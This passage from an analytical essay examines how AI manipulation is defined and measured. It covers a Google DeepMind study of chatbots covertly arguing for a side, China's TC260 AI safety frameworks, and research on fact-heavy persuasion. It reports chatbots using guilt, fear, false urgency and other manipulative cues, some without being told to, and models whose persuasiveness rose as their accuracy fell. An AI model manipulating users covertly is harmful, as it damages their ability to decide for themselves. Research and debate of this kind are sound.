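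About a third of the participants then read cards slanted towards one side. The others chatted with the model for at least five exchanges while it covertly argued for one side. The researchers told the model to use specific manipulative cues with half of this second group. With the other half, they gave it the same kind of goal but didn't tell it to use those cues, and they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

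Afterwards participants recorded their view again and faced choices that seemed to have real consequences. Depending on the subject, they could sign a petition or ask to see an adviser. They could also give up part of a small bonus to support a campaign group, back their investment strategy or try the supplement. At the end, the researchers explained that the campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

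As a stand-in for process harm, the researchers counted eight cues drawn from the 2024 paper:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- "othering and maligning", which means attributing bad qualities to an out-group
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user
- casting doubt on the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The researchers used a second language model to check every reply from the policy studies for these cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when they had told the chatbot to manipulate, and in 8.8% when they had given it only the goal. In separate conversations with simulated participants, the rates were 64.5% and 22.3%. The rate was only 1.9% when the chatbot's task was to help the simulated person decide, which suggests that most of the uninstructed manipulation came from giving the chatbot a side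 to promote.

The cue counts are uncertain because the second model was much less accurate on doubtful cases. Its accuracy was about 95% on clear examples labelled by experts, but only 57% against human raters on a harder set of replies that an earlier version had flagged. Experts who labelled a small sample of the hard cases agreed with the model only slightly more than chance would predict, and they agreed with lay raters no more than chance would predict.

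### What moved the participants

The table shows how many participants' views moved in the direction the chatbot or the cards favoured. A view "strengthened" if it moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, and "flipped" if it crossed the midpoint.

| Outcome | Chatbot told to manipulate | Chatbot given only the goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy view strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
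| Policy view flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Investment choice strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Investment choice flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Supplement preference strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Supplement preference flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |

In finance, the chatbot was far more persuasive than the cards. In health, the version without manipulative instructions did no better than the cards, and did worse at strengthening people's preferences. This is partly because the cards were unusually effective in health, where the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group.

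Telling the chatbot to manipulate made no significant difference in nine of twelve comparisons. The researchers compared the two chatbot versions on four outcomes in each of the three subjects: the two changes of view and the two kinds of commitment. The other three comparisons, one in finance and two in health, all favoured the chatbot with manipulative instructions. The researchers counted cues only in the policy studies, where more than three times as many replies contained cues under those instructions, but none of the four outcomes changed detectably. Cues may have contributed to the differences in finance and health, but this cannot be checked because they were not counted there.

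Participants were less likely to change their view in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. No cue was significantly associated with signing petitions or giving money. These correlations are weak evidence because the researchers did not correct for the number they tested, so some may be flukes, and did not assign cues to conversations at random. A chatbot may appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting, for example, which would produce the correlation even if guilt appeals had no effect.

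Results also varied by country. In policy and health, Indian participants' views strengthened less than those of British and American participants, but Indian participants were more willing to sign up or pay. This matters for a definition based on what a message is likely to do, because the same message might be likely to change behaviour in one country and not in another.

### The link between process and outcome

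El-Sayed and colleagues predicted in 2024 that process harms would tend to cause harmful outcomes. If so, reducing manipulative cues should also reduce those outcomes. The policy studies neither support nor refute this prediction, because of what the researchers compared and measured.

No group talked to an AI that openly argued for one side with honest reasons. Comparing the chatbot with the cards mixes the effect of manipulation with the effect of having a conversation. Comparing the two chatbots doesn't separate manipulation from rational persuasion either, because both had hidden goals. Participants in the policy studies rated the chatbot an average of 3.5 out of 5 for being balanced and objective when it was instructed to manipulate, and 3.7 when it wasn't. Many evidently did not realise that it had taken a side. On the hidden-influence view, both versions may have manipulated them.

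The outcome measure also counts rational persuasion. Someone who moved money into the stable fund because the chatbot clearly explained its advantages counts the same as someone it frightened into doing so. The researchers acknowledge this and call the measure "persuasive efficacy". A changed view is also not a harm in itself. King suggests that certain tactics "may be more likely to result in harmful outcomes", but the studies linked tactics to changes of belief and did not show that the new beliefs were worse for the people who held them.

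The process measure has a similar weakness. It counts all of the chatbot's attempts, including those that participants ignored, so it is closer to measuring possible wrongs than harm. The 2024 prediction concerns people whose ability to decide well has suffered. Testing it would require evidence about how participants made up their minds, such as whether they stood by their choices once they knew about the hidden goal. The researchers told everyone the truth only after recording their final choices.

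## Whether the harm can be identified without political judgements

Google DeepMind's researchers looked for manipulation in how their chatbot argued, and did not ask whether the policies it promoted were good. China's official list of AI risks, the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), covers more than tactics. It comes from TC260, a committee under the country's internet regulator that writes many of China's technical standards for AI. The framework has two entries under the heading "cognitive risks".

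One entry concerns "information cocoons", in which an AI service learns what its users like and gives them more of it until they see little else. The other concerns cognitive warfare, which here includes spreading fake news and extremist content, and interfering in "internal affairs of other countries, social systems, and social order". The two entries and their countermeasures combine several kinds of complaint.

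| What version 1.0 lists | What a judge would have to examine |
|---|---|
| Tailored information that deepens cocoons | How a system selects what each person sees |
| Profiling users' "personal mindset" | What data a company collects and how it uses them |
| Fake news, images, audio and video | Whether the content is false |
| Terrorist and extremist content | What the content advocates |
| Interference with social systems and social order | What changes once people are persuaded |
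| Bots that gain "agenda-setting power" | Whether the bots pose as people, or who ends up setting the agenda |

### Opinions and social order

The complaints about cocoons and profiling concern process rather than any particular opinion. Someone who reads only state newspapers is in a cocoon just as much as someone who reads only dissidents.

Interference with social order is different, because honest argument can cause it. A petition for a new voting system aims to change a social system, and a well-argued case for a general strike may disrupt social order. If the disruption is the harm, persuading people to change the system counts as harmful, but persuading them to keep it doesn't. The English wording also doesn't make clear whose social order it covers. It may refer only to meddling in other countries, which many governments object to, or it may include criticism at home.

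Other parts of version 1.0 refer to opinions more directly. TC260 warns that AI-generated content can threaten "ideological security", and lists among the ethical risks that AI may transform "traditional views on employment, fertility, and education". A couple who decide not to have children after reading widely and thinking hard have departed from a traditional view on fertility without any fault in their reasoning. Zaire, the marketing expert who could not shake off the advertisements for baby products, would not threaten tradition.

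TC260 released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that the new version keeps the overall structure and adds a category for wider effects on society. Some additions describe damage to thinking without mentioning any opinion. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, quote a warning that reliance on AI could erode "independent learning, research, and creative capacity". Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, quotes another, that people may come to depend emotionally on human-like products, which then shape their behaviour. But the concern about traditional opinions remains. Jiang also quotes version 2.0 on the upending of "conventional views on employment, childbirth, and education".

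The current version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026), warns that human-like design in companion and care robots can lead to emotional dependence and manipulation, and so to psychological harm. A regulator could look for this harm without knowing anything about the user's politics.

None of the three versions is binding law. In an interview for CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng calls version 3.0 a yardstick that regulators can use when supervising companies. Sheehan and Singer report that control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far. A company that is unsure what "social order" covers therefore has good reason to read the term broadly.

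Western accounts of harm can be political too. In Google DeepMind's report on AI assistants, Gabriel and colleagues list interference with the "peaceful organisation of social life" among the possible outcome harms. Taken alone, that phrase is hardly narrower than "social order", and a strike would also count as interference. But they use the phrase for a possible result of influence and define manipulation separately, so honest advocacy of a strike would not be manipulative on their account, however disruptive the strike.

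This supports El-Sayed and colleagues' claim that people can agree on process harms more easily than on bad outcomes. People who disagree about whether a strike would be a good thing can still agree that nobody should trick workers into joining it. But that agreement doesn't help much if they disagree about what counts as a trick.

### Unfair blame and exaggerated danger

El-Sayed and colleagues define scapegoating as blaming someone unfairly, and fearmongering as exaggerating a danger. Neither definition mentions political opinions, but applying either requires a judgement about the subject of the message. Suppose a chatbot says that a new power station will poison the town's water. An evaluator can't tell from the wording whether this is fearmongering. They have to find out what the power station would discharge, then decide how much risk justifies such strong language.

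Removing the evaluative words from a measure of manipulation makes it easier to apply but less accurate. If an evaluator instead counted every message that blames a group or frightens the reader, raters would probably agree more often, but the count would include an accurate flood warning and a fair account of who caused a famine. On Noggle's view of manipulation, fear is a fault only when it doesn't suit the situation. The evaluative words keep justified fear and blame out of the count.

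Some cues need less judgement than others. A promise is false if the speaker does not intend to keep it or has no means of doing so. Checking this can be difficult, but people with opposite politics would look for the same evidence. There is no agreed check for "unfair", because two people can accept every fact about a housing shortage and still disagree about who deserves the blame.

### Reversing the policy

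One way to test a cue for political bias is to keep the technique the same, reverse the policy it serves, and see whether the verdict changes.

False urgency is a cue that an evaluator can identify without a political judgement, provided that the urgency concerns something like a deadline and not how much time is left to deal with climate change. For example, a chatbot that favours a fuel tax might tell a user that the public consultation closes at midnight, when it is open for another three weeks. If a chatbot that opposes the tax tells the same lie, the evaluator checks the date and reaches the same verdict on both.

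Evaluators may not be able to identify scapegoating without making political judgements. Suppose a chatbot arguing for rent control says that greedy landlords caused the housing shortage, and one arguing against it says that selfish homeowners caused it by blocking new building. Both messages use the same technique, but an evaluator who thinks landlords are mostly at fault will probably call only the second one scapegoating, while an evaluator who mostly blames homeowners will probably do the opposite.

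However, a verdict can change without the evaluator being biased. If a factory poisoned a river, an honest evaluator should treat a message blaming the factory differently from one blaming the fishermen, because only the first is fair. The test can show only that the verdict depends on something besides the technique. Someone then has to find out whether that is a fact about the river or the evaluator's sympathies.

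Evaluators could use a narrower cue and ask whether the chatbot blamed a group without offering any evidence that the user could check. Both messages about housing would fail if they contained only insults, and might pass if they cited figures on rents and planning refusals. This cue would miss a chatbot that builds an unfair case from carefully selected figures, but evaluators would no longer have to decide who caused the shortage.

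Passing the test doesn't guarantee neutrality either. A rule against every appeal to fear would apply equally to all sides, but it would most restrict campaigns whose whole case is a warning of danger, such as climate change or rising crime. The result also depends on what is reversed. A rule against messages that disturb social order might seem neutral because it treats left-wing and right-wing protests identically, but comparing a call for protest with a call for loyalty makes the bias obvious.

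The same comparison can be made for cognitive warfare by changing who wages it. Jia and Wang (2025), in *生成式人工智能对国际安全的影响*, an article on generative AI and international security, treat it as something many international actors can do. They argue that AI makes cognitive warfare messages quick and cheap to produce, pollutes the information that everyone relies on, and deepens divisions between states. Their argument does not depend on which state sends the messages.

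Other writers are less even-handed. *Chinese Assessments of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an essay in which Huang and Yao complain that Western countries are waging cognitive warfare against China. *Cognitive Warfare* (2026) models such warfare as a sustained contest between attackers and defenders over who can make the better decisions. That definition doesn't refer to any particular opinion and, like Google DeepMind's, concerns how people decide. But the article is meant to help military commanders plan cognitive warfare as well as counter it, so it treats damage to decision-making as something to prevent on their own side and cause on the enemy's. A soldier may be entitled to think this way about an enemy, but a regulator who borrowed the concept would need to drop that asymmetry before applying it to citizens who disagree with one another.

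### Persuasion with facts

Guilt trips and false deadlines may not be how AI systems change most political opinions. In three experiments published in *Science* in 2025 as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people. The chatbots were most persuasive when they packed their replies with factual claims. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made much less difference.

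Rational persuasion consists of giving people facts, so this seems like good news if the claims are accurate. Special training raised the models' persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and the choice of instructions raised it by as much as 27%. But when Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the claims, they found that where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also tended to make it less accurate. That doesn't show that the false claims were what persuaded people, because a model made to produce many facts may just run out of accurate ones.

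A reply full of confident statistics might contain none of the eight cues that Google DeepMind counted. It could still be manipulative under El-Sayed and colleagues' 2024 definition if it misrepresented information in a way likely to damage the user's decision. Whether it met that definition would then depend almost entirely on which of its claims were true, and therefore on who decides what is true.

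Many claims can be checked with little political judgement, since anyone can look up last year's education budget. But economists disagree about how many jobs would be lost if the minimum wage rose, and a fact-checker who marks one estimate as false has taken a position in that debate. Few organisations could check hundreds of thousands of claims by hand, so Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model that could search the web and compared its ratings with those of human fact-checkers. In a country that censors the web, the same method would tend to repeat the censor's omissions.

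In version 1.0, TC260's first countermeasure against cognitive risks is to identify "unexpected, untruthful, and inaccurate outputs" and regulate them according to law. Hackenburg and colleagues were looking for untruthful and inaccurate outputs, but "unexpected" can also cover true outputs that the authorities did not expect.

A regulator could avoid ruling on the truth by comparing what a chatbot says with the source it cites. If the chatbot claims that a study found a loss of 100,000 jobs when the study found 10,000, it has misrepresented the study, whatever effect the minimum wage has on employment. People on both sides could accept that conclusion. The comparison would not catch a chatbot that quotes ten studies correctly and leaves out the ten that disagree. Someone would have to decide which studies a fair summary includes before calling that a misrepresentation.

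### Autonomy as a liberal value

People could object to the value behind a rule even if the rule named no opinions and evaluators applied it consistently. Someone who thinks that family, faith or party should guide a person's choices may not share the liberal concern for autonomy that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum rely on.

The philosopher Ruiping Fan made a version of this objection about medicine in *Self-Determination vs. Family-Determination* (1997). Fan argues that the Western principle of autonomy lets patients judge their own good and promotes individual independence. The East Asian principle, as Fan describes it, leaves decisions to the family, treats the good as objective, and promotes harmonious dependence. Fan regards the two as incommensurable, meaning that no common standard can rank them.

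The difference would matter for an AI system. A dying woman's children might ask a hospital's chatbot to tell her that her tests found nothing serious, so that she will go home and rest. On the hidden-influence view, the chatbot would clearly be manipulating her if it complied. Someone who accepts family-determination could answer that the decision belongs to the family, and that the chatbot would be helping the right people carry it out.

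Not all Confucian philosophers reject individual autonomy. In *Moral Autonomy, Civil Liberties, and Confucianism* (2002), Joseph Chan finds a conception of moral autonomy within Confucian ethics that can support toleration and freedom to a degree. Chan thinks personal autonomy, the liberal idea of running one's own life, gives civil liberties a stronger justification, and that Confucians could adopt it by revising their tradition.

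Official Chinese documents also give some weight to individual choice. Version 1.0 refers to users' rights "to control, to be informed, and to choose" when companies handle their data, and version 2.0 describes the loss of independent learning as a risk. This is limited evidence of agreement, because a government can want citizens who are hard for foreigners to fool without wanting them to make up their own minds about everything.

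Defenders of the autonomy-based account can reply that a procedural notion of autonomy is neutral between opinions. It also doesn't require people to value independence. If the dying woman had said beforehand, knowing what it could mean, that her children should decide what to tell her, her choice to defer to them would have been autonomous. The procedural notion conflicts only with the view that nobody needed to ask her.

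It may also be possible to define manipulation without relying on autonomy or an outside standard of truth. On Klenk's indifference view, a regulator would ask how a company chose its chatbot's methods. Training records could show that the company rewarded the chatbot for whatever changed users' votes, regardless of whether it gave them reasons. The regulator wouldn't need an opinion on the election to check this. On Noggle's 1996 version of the mistake view, a party that spreads a rumour it believes to be false is trying to manipulate voters, whether or not the rumour is true.

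Both approaches have political problems. If manipulation is judged by the influencer's own standard, sincere people cannot manipulate. Officials who believe their propaganda would escape a rule that caught a cynical colleague publishing the same text, so the rule would be most lenient with fanatics. The indifference view needs some account of what a reason is. "Your ancestors would be ashamed of you" may state a serious consideration in a family that honours its ancestors, and sound like mere pressure in one that doesn't. If the regulator decides which it is, the rule again depends on a judgement about values, but if the influencer decides, sincere believers again have an easy excuse.

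Klenk's definition also leaves open whether manipulation is bad, so anyone who calls it a harm has to add a value. That value can be less demanding than the full liberal ideal of an independent life. Hardly anyone, in Beijing or Washington, wants to be tricked, and a rule against tricking people could be based on that. A government that accepted the rule would have to apply it to its own messages as well as its critics'.
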